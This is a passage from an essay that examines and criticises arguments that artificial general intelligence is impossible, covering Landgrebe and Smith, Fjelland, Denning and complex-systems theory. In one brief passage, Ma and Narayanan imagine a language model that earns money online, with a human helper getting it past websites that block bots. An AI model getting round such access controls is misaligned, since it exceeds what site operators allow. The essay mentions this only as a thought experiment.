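The story of Mary and Jack also establishes less than it seems to. It shows that nobody could have predicted Jack's reply, but that includes Mary, and she carried on talking to him. A partner in conversation has to say something suitable next, and usually many different things would be suitable. A language model does need its training text to resemble the text it will be given, which is the subject of the second hurdle.

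### Why there can never be enough data

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that there are countless kinds of sentence, with new ones appearing as others die out. Landgrebe and Smith add that speakers also choose a topic, tone, volume and style, mostly without noticing, and combine them with gestures and glances. Listeners may be trusting, suspicious or only half attending. Landgrebe and Smith argue that each combination is a rare event, so no collection of recorded conversations could cover them all. They imagine a robot policeman arriving at a road accident. "Hello, I am your automated police officer Hal" would not do, because the robot would have to find the right words for these particular people and their distress.

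Landgrebe and Smith's companion paper, *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), explains why rarity matters so much to them. It lists four conditions for machine learning: (1) examples pair an input with the right output, (2) the examples are in digital form, (3) similar inputs usually go with similar outputs, and (4) there are a great many examples. Spam filtering meets all four, because millions of people sort their email with some care. Predicting the oil price fails the third, because political events have no consistent relation to the price. In their view, open conversation fails the third and the fourth.

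They add that a trained model goes wrong without warning under distribution shift. On 7 January 2019 they gave Google Translate a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run. It returned "We have ordered flour to run", because *Mehl* means flour and the training text contained too few examples of the military habit of using surnames without a title.

The weakness is real, but the authors make a mistake in explaining why networks handle context badly. They write that the Transformer encodes each sentence as a single list of 1,024 numbers and so loses the relations between the words. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design on which today's large language models are based. It actually keeps a separate list for each word or piece of a word, and at every layer it computes how much each one bears on the others. The system they examined translated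 one sentence at a time, so it did lose the relations between sentences, but its developers could change that by giving it longer passages.

They also thought the Transformer's translations were poor. It scored 28.4 from English to German and 41.8 from English to French, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. They estimated that an average bilingual speaker would score 75 to 85. That estimate is doubtful because, as they point out themselves, most sentences have several good translations, and the scale rewards only those that resemble the human translations used for comparison.

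The harder question about the second hurdle is how people get over it, since a child also learns to talk from a limited sample. Landgrebe and Smith answer that people do not start from nothing. Experiments show that infants keep track of solid objects before they learn any grammar, and Landgrebe and Smith call it naive to expect a model to manage without similar built-in abilities. In the June paper they add that people have intentions, so a person addressed in a language she doesn't know can still do something sensible, such as gesture or give up.

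This answer changes the argument, because if innate knowledge and intentions let people cope with endless variety after hearing only a little of it, then the barrier for machines is the lack of whatever people have, not the variety itself. The infant experiments show how humans cope with variety, but they don't show that this is the only way.

### What speakers leave unsaid

The third hurdle is that speakers rely on listeners to fill in what they leave unsaid. Landgrebe and Smith compare "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" with "The cat caught the mouse because it was quick". Anyone who knows about cats and mice can tell that "it" is the mouse in the first and the cat in the second, though the grammar is identical. Their June paper gives a harder example, a question about whether someone has been in touch with the Holy Spirit or the Pope lately, followed by "How has he been?"

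Listeners silently fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid, so a transcript records what Mary and Jack said but not what each took the other to mean. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there can be no training data for interpretation, an essential link between one remark and the next.

The premise is true, but a machine might learn interpretation from its effects. Suppose the story about the slow mouse continues for a page. A network that has worked out which animal was slow will predict the later sentences better than one that hasn't, so training favours whatever helps it work that out. Children never observe anyone's interpretations either. The problem is more serious for tone of voice and facial expression, which a transcript leaves out. This may partly explain the insistence on speech and sight.

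### Their verdicts on the methods of 2019

Landgrebe and Smith reviewed the deep learning methods of the day to see whether any could overcome these obstacles. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, had done well at forecasting road traffic, solar power and electricity use. Landgrebe and Smith thought this was because such data have few dimensions, long records and regular daily and weekly rhythms, whereas conversation is erratic and varies as much as human life does. They allowed that booking a haircut or a hotel room might be an exception, stereotyped enough for a network to learn.

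A generative adversarial network consists of two networks, one that produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator that evaluates them. Landgrebe and Smith argued that a discriminator for language would first have to learn to tell meaningful utterances from meaningless ones, and that nobody could assemble the examples because meaning depends on context. This slightly misdescribes the method, because the standard discriminator learns only to tell real samples from generated ones, which requires a large stock of real text but no labels for meaning.

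AlphaGo used reinforcement learning when it played against itself. In this method, a machine tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to a higher score. The rules of Go determine the score, so a computer can play an enormous number of games without a person marking them. Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody can define such a score for conversation, because people do not win conversations, or at least not in a way a machine could measure consistently.

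The critics supported this with two attempts to score conversation. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce was optimised for the number of turns in a session. Another group trained a system on machine-generated dialogue, rewarding it for avoiding dull phrases, not repeating itself and staying consistent in the short term. The critics called the results "appalling". They were right that these were poor measures of good conversation, but they assumed that a score has to come from a fixed rule. It can also come from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and developers later trained chatbots this way.

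The last system Landgrebe and Smith considered was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. They granted that it was good at some basic tasks, such as filling gaps in a text. But it answered only 4.1% of questions correctly on the one test they thought relevant to dialogue, where a typical question was which American state is the largest by land area. They took this as a sign that treating language purely as sequences of words achieves little. But nobody had trained GPT-2 specifically to answer questions, and one system's low score is evidence of a limit only if there is reason to think its successors would do no better. Landgrebe and Smith's reason was that neural networks need the assumptions of stochastic process models, but predicting the next word doesn't require those assumptions.

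Landgrebe and Smith were not pessimistic about all AI. Landgrebe's company, Cognotekt, had software in use that checked about 70,000 repair bills for car windows a year. Neural networks corrected and tagged the text, other programs turned it into logical formulas, and a theorem prover compared these with the standards for such repairs. The software referred to a person anything it could not interpret. Landgrebe and Smith report an error rate below 0.3%, against 0.5% for the best human checkers, but these are the developers' own figures. The system also depends on ontologies that experts write by hand for each domain, the kind of ready-made inventory Cantwell Smith distrusted. This dependence may matter little for car windows, and Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the approach would lead to general intelligence.

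### What they predicted

The two papers contain several forecasts, some of them stated as impossibilities. The table sets each beside the assumption it depends on.

| Prediction in 2019 | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Nobody will ever have enough data to train a machine for open conversation. | A network must have seen something close to each situation it will meet. |
| Social chatbots will give themselves away at once, with bland answers that become less coherent as the conversation continues. | Chatbots copy whatever followed similar strings in training, and cannot use the conversation so far as context. |
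| Reinforcement learning cannot produce a system able to pass the Turing test. | A machine can score only what a fixed rule can score, and nothing in conversation counts as winning. |
| In the medium term, automated systems will satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests. | Customers will simplify what they say if it gets them a quick answer. |
| Machine learning alone cannot run critical systems such as cars or intensive care units, though driving on highways in near-average weather will soon be possible. | Networks fail on unfamiliar inputs without noticing. |
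| More memory and computing power will not produce intentions or consciousness. | A machine does only what people know how to describe and order it to do. |

The second is the easiest to test, since anyone can talk to a chatbot for an hour, and the written conversations of the following years were evidence against it. In the same passage, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that XiaoIce's flaws would prevent "any sane user" from forming a long-term relationship with it. Microsoft's researchers had reported that many of its 660 million users had done so. A company's account of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Landgrebe and Smith offered no evidence about users.

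The first prediction is harder to test because nobody can say beforehand how much data is enough, and any machine that does converse can be said to have had enough.

The last one is about consciousness and intentions more than behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith call it "magical thinking" to expect these to emerge once computers are large enough. They cite Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In a footnote they admit that reinforcement learning and adversarial learning are notable exceptions to the idea that a machine cannot learn anything new. These are large exceptions, because if a trained system can find moves in Go that nobody ordered, Lovelace's remark does not by itself show that such a system will never hold a conversation.

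### An entity that could evolve to converse

Landgrebe and Smith make a more important concession in another footnote in the June version. They write that an entity would not need human DNA and neurons to pass the Turing test. Any entity with real intentions, and with a capacity to modify itself comparable to inherited changes in genes, could evolve to pass it, given enough time and pressure from its environment. They add that a single entity could do this within its lifetime, if it lived long enough.

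Dreyfus made a similar allowance for an artificial agent with a body. Here the concession is a problem for the second line of the argument. Evolution needed no mathematical model of dialogue to produce creatures that talk, and the concession extends this to non-human entities. So something can acquire the ability to converse even if nobody can describe that ability mathematically, and the lack of such a description does not by itself rule out a machine that acquires it by training.

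Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the entity has real intentions from the outset, so selection has something to work on, while a network has none and nobody knows how to supply them. They argue similarly about personal history. For any detail a questioner asks about a human life, there is a fact of the matter, even if the person has forgotten it. A machine would have only a cover story, like a spy's. It would have to invent whatever the story left out, as some people with dementia do to hide memory lapses, and Landgrebe and Smith expected a patient interrogator to notice.

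But the argument now depends on whether a system without a life and purposes of its own could talk as if it had them. That is not a mathematical question, and the Markov property has no bearing on it. An actor can play a character for an evening without having lived the character's life, though the actor has another life to draw on.

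## 2020: Fjelland's argument from tacit knowledge

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, published his paper in June 2020, a year after Landgrebe and Smith first argued that no machine would ever hold a conversation. He agreed that AGI is impossible in principle, but he argued from Dreyfus rather than from mathematics, drawing particularly on the idea that people know a great deal they cannot state. Neural networks also learn things nobody has stated, so he needed a further reason why they would fall short. He took that reason from Dreyfus too, arguing that computers are not in the world.

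### Knowing more than one can tell

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the phrase "tacit knowledge" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later explained it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and one who starts to fall to the right turns it to the right, so the bicycle follows a series of slight curves. Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of unbalance, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In the usual simplified form,

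$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $r$ is the radius of the curve, $\theta$ the angle of lean, $v$ the speed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who leans five degrees at 5 metres per second has to follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is about 7 metres. Children manage this without knowing the formula, and knowing it would not make them ride any better.

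The example shows that the rider cannot give a description of the skill and doesn't need one. It doesn't show that the skill is beyond description, since Polanyi described it, and an engineer could put his formula into a machine that steers. Kurt Fenstermacher (2005), in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge*, argued more generally that people's inability to put knowledge into words does not mean that nobody can represent it formally.

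Polanyi also claimed that stated knowledge depends on skills, and this matters more to Fjelland. Students learn to carry out physics experiments from someone who knows the trade, and without that training they could not do much with their textbooks. The Dreyfus brothers made a related point about expert systems, programs that engineers built from rules supplied by specialists such as doctors. When experts try to spell out what they do, they usually fall back on something closer to a beginner's rules, so a program built on their answers misses the expertise.

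### The world as a set of formulas

Like Dreyfus, Fjelland traces the ideal of fully explicit knowledge back to Plato and follows it through the scientific revolution. Galileo wrote that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics. The French mathematician Pierre Simon de Laplace held that anyone who knew the complete state of the universe at one moment could work out its state at any other. Alan Turing referred to Laplace in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence and said the predictions he had in mind were more practicable than Laplace's.

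Fjelland thinks scientists and philosophers have since mistaken this idealised world for the real one. His main modern example is the historian Yuval Harari, who argues that if emotions and desires are only "biochemical algorithms", computers will be able to decipher them better than any human. Fjelland asks how Harari's own statement could be true if it, too, is only the result of chemical algorithms. This objection is weak, because a pocket calculator's answers are only the result of electrical events and are still nearly always true.

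Fjelland takes a better objection from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that even the most abstract science rests on the everyday world. Husserl pointed out that Einstein's theory of relativity depends on the experiments of the physicist Albert Michelson. Scientists have to move around, handle instruments and talk to colleagues to carry out such experiments. This persuasively explains how people come to know physics, but it does not show that what happens in a body cannot be calculated. People needed eyes to discover how light behaves, but its behavior can still be calculated. Fjelland therefore needs another reason to think machines cannot cope with the everyday world, and he looks for it partly in AI's record outside games.

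### From games to hospitals

Fjelland grants AlphaGo only a restricted kind of tacit knowledge. He says this knowledge belongs to the idealised world of science, which is fundamentally different from the human world Dreyfus had in mind.

Fjelland's best case is IBM's program Watson. In 2011 it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear an answer and have to supply the question. Watson had 200 million pages of information and no internet connection. It won more than three times as much money as either of its opponents, Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had beaten Jennings. IBM then announced that it would turn Watson into a medical super-doctor, since a program with access to all the medical literature should diagnose better than any human. Some of the projects closed, others failed spectacularly, and only assistants for routine tasks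 remained.

Sick people search for their symptoms, so Google's researchers used the searches that correlated best with flu to map its spread faster than doctors could report it. In 2013 their model estimated twice as many visits to the doctor as the American health authorities reported. Fjelland explains that the model had probably relied partly on searches that people make in winter for other reasons. He also describes a network that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy by detecting snow in the picture. The researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would produce this fault, to test whether a method for explaining classifiers would expose it. Fjelland mistakenly presents the fault as an accident that they discovered.

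These are examples of distribution shift, and they show that success on one set of data may not carry over to another, but not that it never will. Fjelland also cites DeepMind's losses, which rose from 154 million dollars in 2016 to 572 million in 2018, as "hardly a sign of success". A research company's spending is poor evidence of what its programs can eventually do.

It is also hard to say where the idealised world ends. Go clearly belongs to it, but it is less clear that a photograph of a cat on a sofa does, because nobody laid down rules for how cats may look. Fjelland answers that people select data, usually with some model in mind, and that data ultimately consist of numbers. But that is true of any recording, including a film of a hospital ward or everything a person has ever written. If all of it counts as idealised, then his claim is that a machine cannot learn to deal with the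 human world from any number of records of it. Watson's failure supports the weaker claim that the records available in the 2010s, and the methods for using them, were not good enough.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had made a similar distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He used the term computer power for the ability to run algorithms very fast. Human reason, as Fjelland explains it, also includes two of Aristotle's virtues, prudence (the ability to make the right decision in a concrete situation) and wisdom (the ability to see the whole). Weizenbaum concluded that computer power could not replace human reason because prudence and wisdom are not algorithmic.

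"Not algorithmic" can mean that nobody can write the procedure down or that no procedure exists. Recognising a cat is not algorithmic in the first sense, yet trained networks do it. Weizenbaum's argument requires the second sense, and doctors' inability to explain their good decisions is no evidence for that. He also held that computers should not replace human reason, a separate claim that could be right even if computers were able to replace it.

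### Correlation, cause and intervention

Watson and the flu model found patterns in data. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, wrote that correlations would make the traditional scientific method obsolete once there was enough data. Fjelland replies that science and everyday life both depend on knowing causes, and he makes causation the test case for his whole argument.

Correlation runs both ways, since if A correlates with B, then B correlates with A. Causation runs one way. Fjelland remarks that his age correlates with the price of petrol and that neither causes the other. One might still hope to define a cause as something that makes its effect more frequent:

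$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C)$$

The left side is the probability of E given C, and the right side is its probability without C. Fjelland's example is the London physician John Snow, who compared cholera deaths around 1850 by water company. The Southwark and Vauxhall company drew its water from a polluted stretch of the Thames, and 315 people died per 10,000 households it supplied, compared with 37 for the Lambeth Company and 59 for the rest of London.

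A gap like this can appear when the water makes no difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that cholera killed 300 per 10,000 in crowded houses and 100 in uncrowded ones, whoever supplied them. If three quarters of company A's houses were crowded and only a quarter of company B's, A's customers would die at a rate of 250 and B's at 150. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $P(E \mid do(C))$ for the probability of E when someone brings C about, to distinguish it from the probability of E when C merely happens to be present. If crowding, $z$, is the only thing that distorts the comparison, one can calculate the first from the second:

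$$P(E \mid do(C)) = \sum_z P(E \mid C, z)\,P(z)$$

With as many crowded houses as uncrowded ones, the answer is 200 for both companies, so changing company would save nobody.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test", which a machine would pass if it answered causal questions as easily as a three-year-old. They thought machine learning had made no progress on this in thirty years because its programs still found correlations, working "almost entirely in an associative mode". Their solution was to give the machine a model of how causes operate. Fjelland agrees with them about the problem but rejects this solution, because he thinks nobody can have a model of reality, only models of simplified aspects of it. He argues that answering causal questions requires the ability to intervene in the world, which computers lack because they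 have no bodies.

The remark about models is true, but it applies to people as well. Snow's simplified idea of cholera left out bacteria, and it was good enough to act on. People can also draw some causal conclusions without intervening. Anyone who knows that crowding is the only complication can do the calculation above without changing the water supply. Fjelland explains that researchers investigated whether smoking causes lung cancer by comparing the backgrounds of people with and without the disease, because nobody would wait decades for an experiment. He also writes that the cholera epidemic ended after Snow sealed a pump. Snow admitted that the attacks had already declined before the pump went out of use, so Snow's comparison of the water companies was better evidence than his intervention.

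Fjelland could still argue that Snow knew what to compare. People may be able to draw causal conclusions from figures only because they have spent their lives pushing things and seeing what happens. This is a plausible account of how people learn about causes, but it leaves open whether a machine could get the same knowledge another way, for instance from the enormous amount people have written about what they did and what happened next.

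Fjelland's own evidence about machines is out of date and was never quite relevant to deep learning. He talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize, an annual award for the most human-like program, and asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but changed the subject when he asked why. Fjelland says that any child could have explained. But Mitsuku worked mainly from patterns and replies that people had written by hand, so its failure is evidence about the kind of program Dreyfus had criticised. Chatbots based on large language models now answer the handshake question and can explain why it sounds silly. That isn't strong evidence of causal understanding either, because handshakes are a familiar subject. A better test would use a mechanism invented for the purpose, so that no description of it could be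 in the training text.

Machines can also intervene, at least in some settings. Systems that learn games by reinforcement do so with every move. A language model with access to a computer can change one line of a faulty program, run it again and see whether the fault has gone. This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which everything is kept the same except one circumstance. Fjelland quotes it as the way to identify a cause. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that causal understanding comes from this loop of acting and observing, and that the loop need not be physical. They note that language models perform significantly better when they can use tools. Some of the improvement has nothing to do with causes, since a calculator makes a model's arithmetic more accurate without teaching it why anything happens.

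Others thought that causal reasoning would not be enough even if machines mastered it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) concludes that computation cannot produce understanding. Unlike Fjelland's objection, this one would apply equally to a robot that could move objects.

### What "not in the world" rules out

If computers can acquire skills nobody can state, and can act on at least some surroundings and learn from the results, Fjelland's conclusion depends on what he means by saying that they are not in the world. He explains it with a story from the American writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled and conscientious psychiatrist sees one patient after another. Some are suicidal, some have terrible nightmares, and some are sure that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. The psychiatrist does his best, but they all get worse. Roszak then adds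 that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners there. Fjelland says that no knowledge of brain chemistry would help anyone understand these patients, and that people can understand them to some degree because people are also in the world.

"In the world" might mean only causal contact, where a system affects its surroundings and is affected by them. *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (2026) uses this idea to explain why image classifiers fail in unfamiliar conditions. They learn from passive data, which doesn't show what their own actions would have changed. On this reading, Fjelland's argument describes a problem engineers could fix. A robot has causal contact with its surroundings, and so, within limits, does a program that operates a computer. If this is all he means, AGI is not impossible in principle.

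He may mean a body, since he writes that computers are not in the world "because they are not embodied". *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* (2021) takes the strictest view, that intelligence needs an organic body. The obvious objection is that people can build robots, and the forum post *There's a bad argument against AGI risk that goes kinda like this* raises it against another author who made embodiment a condition. Fjelland could reply that a robot's body is the wrong sort, but he does not say what the right sort would be.

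Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that a program could do all four if its symbols were grounded, meaning consistently tied to something outside them. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money online in a fixed time. It could sell code or data processing, see which earned more, and do more of that. A human helper would transfer the money and get the model past websites that block bots.

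The example shows that a great deal of human work needs no body, but it doesn't entirely answer Fjelland, because the agent borrows a body for any task that needs one. Ma and Narayanan concede that the agent might lack physical intuition, which they say intelligence does not require. But many of the problems an AGI would have to handle involve objects and people's bodies. Ma and Narayanan also expect that artificial intelligence will probably first arise in embodied systems, since a digital environment rich enough to replace the physical one would be hard to build.

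Roszak's story fits best with a third meaning, a life among people. Early in the paper, Fjelland writes that computers will never have human-like intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This makes his claim conditional, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the goal is impossible in principle. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) describes in detail how humans develop, from learning that begins before birth to education and the awareness of death. This account explains how people come to understand one another, but the dispute is about whether there is another way to do so.

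Most of Roszak's readers have never been in a concentration camp. They understand the patients because of one sentence about where the office is and what they have read and heard about such places. This suggests that text can carry a good deal of the context Fjelland has in mind. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which is why language models can produce human-like text without having mental capacities. A model that has learned those patterns could respond to the news about Buchenwald roughly as a well-read person would.

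Fjelland would say that the model still does not understand, because it has never been afraid or lost anyone. That may well be true. But he allows that an AGI might be weak AI, so a lack of understanding does not rule out AGI. To show that a machine without a human life cannot be an AGI, he needs a task that it will fail for that reason. In 2020 he could use Mitsuku as an example. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, which is mostly a warning that technology weakens human skills, he gives a new one. He argues that a computer that is not in the world cannot tell an object from a representation of it, and that chatbots will therefore always be unreliable. The first claim comes from Cantwell Smith, and the second does not follow from it. Calculators are very reliable without making this distinction, and people often get things wrong even though they can make it.

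### Readers, and Denning's restatement

The paper reached far more people than academic philosophy usually does. Altmetric, a company that counts online mentions of research, gave it a score of 752 in April 2024, when the journal's average was about 25. Of the 458 X accounts Altmetric found sharing the paper, 83% belonged to members of the public and 14% to scientists. By April 2026 the index Scinapse listed 200 citations of it. These numbers measure attention, not agreement, and much of the debate over Fjelland's thesis, including Ma and Narayanan's contribution, does not mention him.

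The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati drew a different lesson from Polanyi. In "Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge" (Communications of the ACM, February 2021), he wrote that tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle for early AI, especially in perception, but that researchers now wanted machines to learn everything from examples. He asked whether it was forbidden to give AI systems knowledge that people can state. On this view, deep learning handles tacit knowledge rather well, and the neglected problem is how to use explicit knowledge.

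Another computer scientist, Peter Denning, gives the fullest recent restatement of the older view. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, he and Ted Lewis had written only that general intelligence "may be beyond the reach of machines". Denning (2026) is much firmer in *Turing's Mistake*. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

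Denning's central argument concerns what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can process. Tacit knowledge is hard to encode, and nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. Denning says a virtuoso violinist plays beautifully but cannot describe to a pupil how to do it.

The violinist is an awkward example for Fjelland, because pupils do learn the violin. They watch, try, and listen to a teacher who tells them that the last attempt was worse. Polanyi said that people pass on skills in this way, through practice with someone who has them, even when neither person can describe the skill. Training a network on examples and corrections also needs no description. Denning adds that a robot might imitate the player but could not grasp how the player feels. That claim is about experience and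 does not show that the robot would play badly.

Denning also believes that neural networks develop their own tacit knowledge, which people cannot read, and that human and machine tacit knowledge are "aliens across an uncrossable divide". If so, a machine can hold knowledge that nobody encoded for it, and the representation problem no longer shows that machines cannot have tacit knowledge. His remaining claim is that the machine's knowledge differs from ours. It might differ a great deal and still be enough for most of what people do, just as a submarine can cross a harbour without swimming.

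## 2022: the argument from complex systems

In 2022, Landgrebe and Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which extends their argument about conversation to everything that takes general intelligence. They argue that engineers lack the mathematics they would need to build a machine with general intelligence, whereas Fjelland had argued that computers lack the place in the world that people have.

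They are materialists and don't think the mind contains anything non-physical. In their view the processes that make up a mind are lawful, but people cannot discover all the laws and put them together in one model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human organism.
2. To build an AGI, engineers would have to emulate that system in software.
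3. They can emulate a system only if they have a synoptic and adequate mathematical model of it.
4. Nobody can produce such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

A synoptic model covers the whole behaviour of a system, and an adequate one predicts that behaviour well enough for engineers to use. Landgrebe and Smith say that scientists understand the path from the eye to conscious sight quite well, but have no model that would let engineers replace the nerve tissue along it to cure a visual impairment. Engineers have done something similar for hearing without such a model. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, and many deaf people can follow speech with one. But the implant relies heavily on the wearer's brain to interpret the signals, and an AGI would have no such brain.

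Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just very difficult, and compare it to a perpetual-motion machine. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Barry Smith says that overcoming the obstacle to AGI would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that his program existed. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction, and instead infer that nobody will ever succeed from the failures so far and from features of complex systems that make modelling hard.

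### Before and after the reactor goes out of control

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if explicit equations can capture its behaviour. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a summary from USI, a Swiss university with which Landgrebe is affiliated, gives the motion of the planets and the combustion engine as examples. The climate, the stock market and living organisms are complex systems. A neural network with billions of parameters is extremely complicated, but they count it as a logic system rather than a complex one because the parameters determine what it computes.

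Their most useful example is a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system while it works and becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. Each atom that splits in a reactor releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. If each split leads on average to $k$ more, then $N$ splits in one generation lead to

$$N_n = N k^n$$

splits after $n$ generations. Operators keep $k$ at 1 by moving rods that absorb neutrons. At 1.001 the rate would grow 2.7 times in a thousand generations, so the control has to be good, but as long as everything stays where the designers put it, a few equations predict the reactor's power. In a meltdown, fuel, metal and concrete melt together, hydrogen may collect and explode, and the wind determines where the radioactive material lands. The equations were about rods and channels that no longer exist.

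The laws of physics are the same before and after the accident, but afterward a few quantities are no longer enough to describe what happens. This suggests that "logic" and "complex" describe conditions a thing can be in, rather than two kinds of thing, and that engineers create the orderly condition by enclosing and controlling part of nature. This is a good explanation of why mathematics works well in technology and much less well on economies or animals.

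The example also raises a problem for the premise that engineers need a synoptic model. The reactor's builders did not have one, since they could not have predicted a meltdown in detail. They had a model of the behaviour they wanted and a means of keeping the reactor within it. Landgrebe and Smith allow that engineers don't always need a mathematical model, as long as they can test what they have built. They say there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, yet people make tyres that work. If testing is sometimes enough, engineers might also find a machine that behaves intelligently by testing many candidates, which is roughly how they develop neural networks. But tests can miss failures, since a tyre that grips on every road in the trial may still fail on ice.

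### The seven properties

Landgrebe and Smith name seven properties that distinguish complex systems. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, explains each of them.

Complex systems are evolutionary, meaning that their parts come and go, new kinds of part appear and the boundary moves. An embryo starts as a single cell and soon has nerve, muscle and blood cells, which interact in ways that nothing in the first cell did. Physicists describe a system by its phase space, the set of states it can be in. A pendulum's phase space is every combination of angle and speed, and it stays the same as the pendulum swings. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the phase space of an evolving system changes, so no one can specify in advance which states a model must cover.

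Interactions in complex systems are element-dependent, meaning that how two parts interact depends on what kinds of part they are. By contrast, the gravitational attraction between two planets depends only on their masses and positions. In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from ATP, a molecule that supplies the cell with energy, and attaches it to a protein, which changes what the protein does. The three molecules have different roles and cannot swap them. An element's role can also change, as when some proteins become active kinases after receiving a phosphate group.

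Complex systems show force overlay, meaning that the four basic forces of physics act in them together. In a human body, gravity pulls blood towards the feet, electromagnetism holds molecules together and carries nerve signals, the strong force holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force makes a little radioactive potassium decay. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model the combined effect exactly. But the same four forces act in a pocket calculator, and its designers can ignore most of them. Neuroscientists can also ignore most of them. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with equations for electrical currents alone, and the equations worked very well. Force overlay therefore does little to support the argument.

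Complex systems are also non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over time in one history differs from the average over all possible histories. Roughly one person in seven speaks Mandarin, but hardly anyone spends a seventh of a lifetime speaking it, because people's language depends on where they grew up. Figures for all of humanity are therefore a poor guide to what one person will say. Landgrebe and Smith explain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that they came to regard non-ergodicity as the formal core of their argument.

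A driven system has a supply of energy that keeps it from reaching equilibrium. A cup of coffee has no such supply, so it cools to room temperature and then stops changing. A person gets energy from food, and so stays at about 37 degrees and keeps moving.

Context-dependence means that the system's border with its surroundings and the range of things it can do keep shifting. Oxygen in a room is part of a person's surroundings, but a few seconds after a breath it is part of their blood. The right length of a pause in conversation, which Landgrebe and Smith had discussed in 2019, is a behavioural example.

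The last property is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones even though nothing happens by chance. The gap between two nearly identical starting points grows roughly as

$$d(t) \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $d_0$ is the first gap and $\lambda$ sets how fast it grows. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately then gains less than a week of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately gains about twenty days. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that even approximate models of a complex system are bound to fail, because their results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This applies to someone who has to predict far ahead without looking again. Someone who looks out of the window every morning can correct the forecast before the error has grown much, and people deal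 with most of life in that way.

### How much the list proves

Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex, and that a logic system has none of them. By that rule, the brain is obviously complex. But a combustion engine, supposedly a typical logic system, is driven, since it runs as long as it has fuel. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of the blog, gives the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, as a simple illustration of complexity. It is chaotic, but any physics student can write down its equations. If these systems count as complex, then it is false that no complex system has a model good enough for engineering.

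The premise is more plausible if it covers only systems with all seven properties, such as organisms and societies, which nobody has come close to modelling as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith point out that there is no mathematical model of even an archaeum, a single-celled organism without a nucleus, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. The 2023 review in Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody could model the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and researchers had mapped every connection between them. This is good evidence that emulating a human brain would be extremely hard. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could not reach similar abilities without emulating an organism.

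Landgrebe and Smith also sometimes define "complex" in a way that assumes their conclusion. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage from the book that describes complex systems as those that people cannot model well enough for reliable use in technology. He remarks that, almost by definition, such a system has no predictive model. If that is what "complex" means, complex systems lack adequate models by definition, but Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that human intelligence comes from such a system, and listing the seven properties does not show it. If "complex" only means having the properties, the brain easily qualifies, but the claim that complex systems lack adequate models needs a separate defence. The argument works only if "complex" has the same meaning throughout.

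### What they take from Prigogine and from Thurner, Klimek and Hanel

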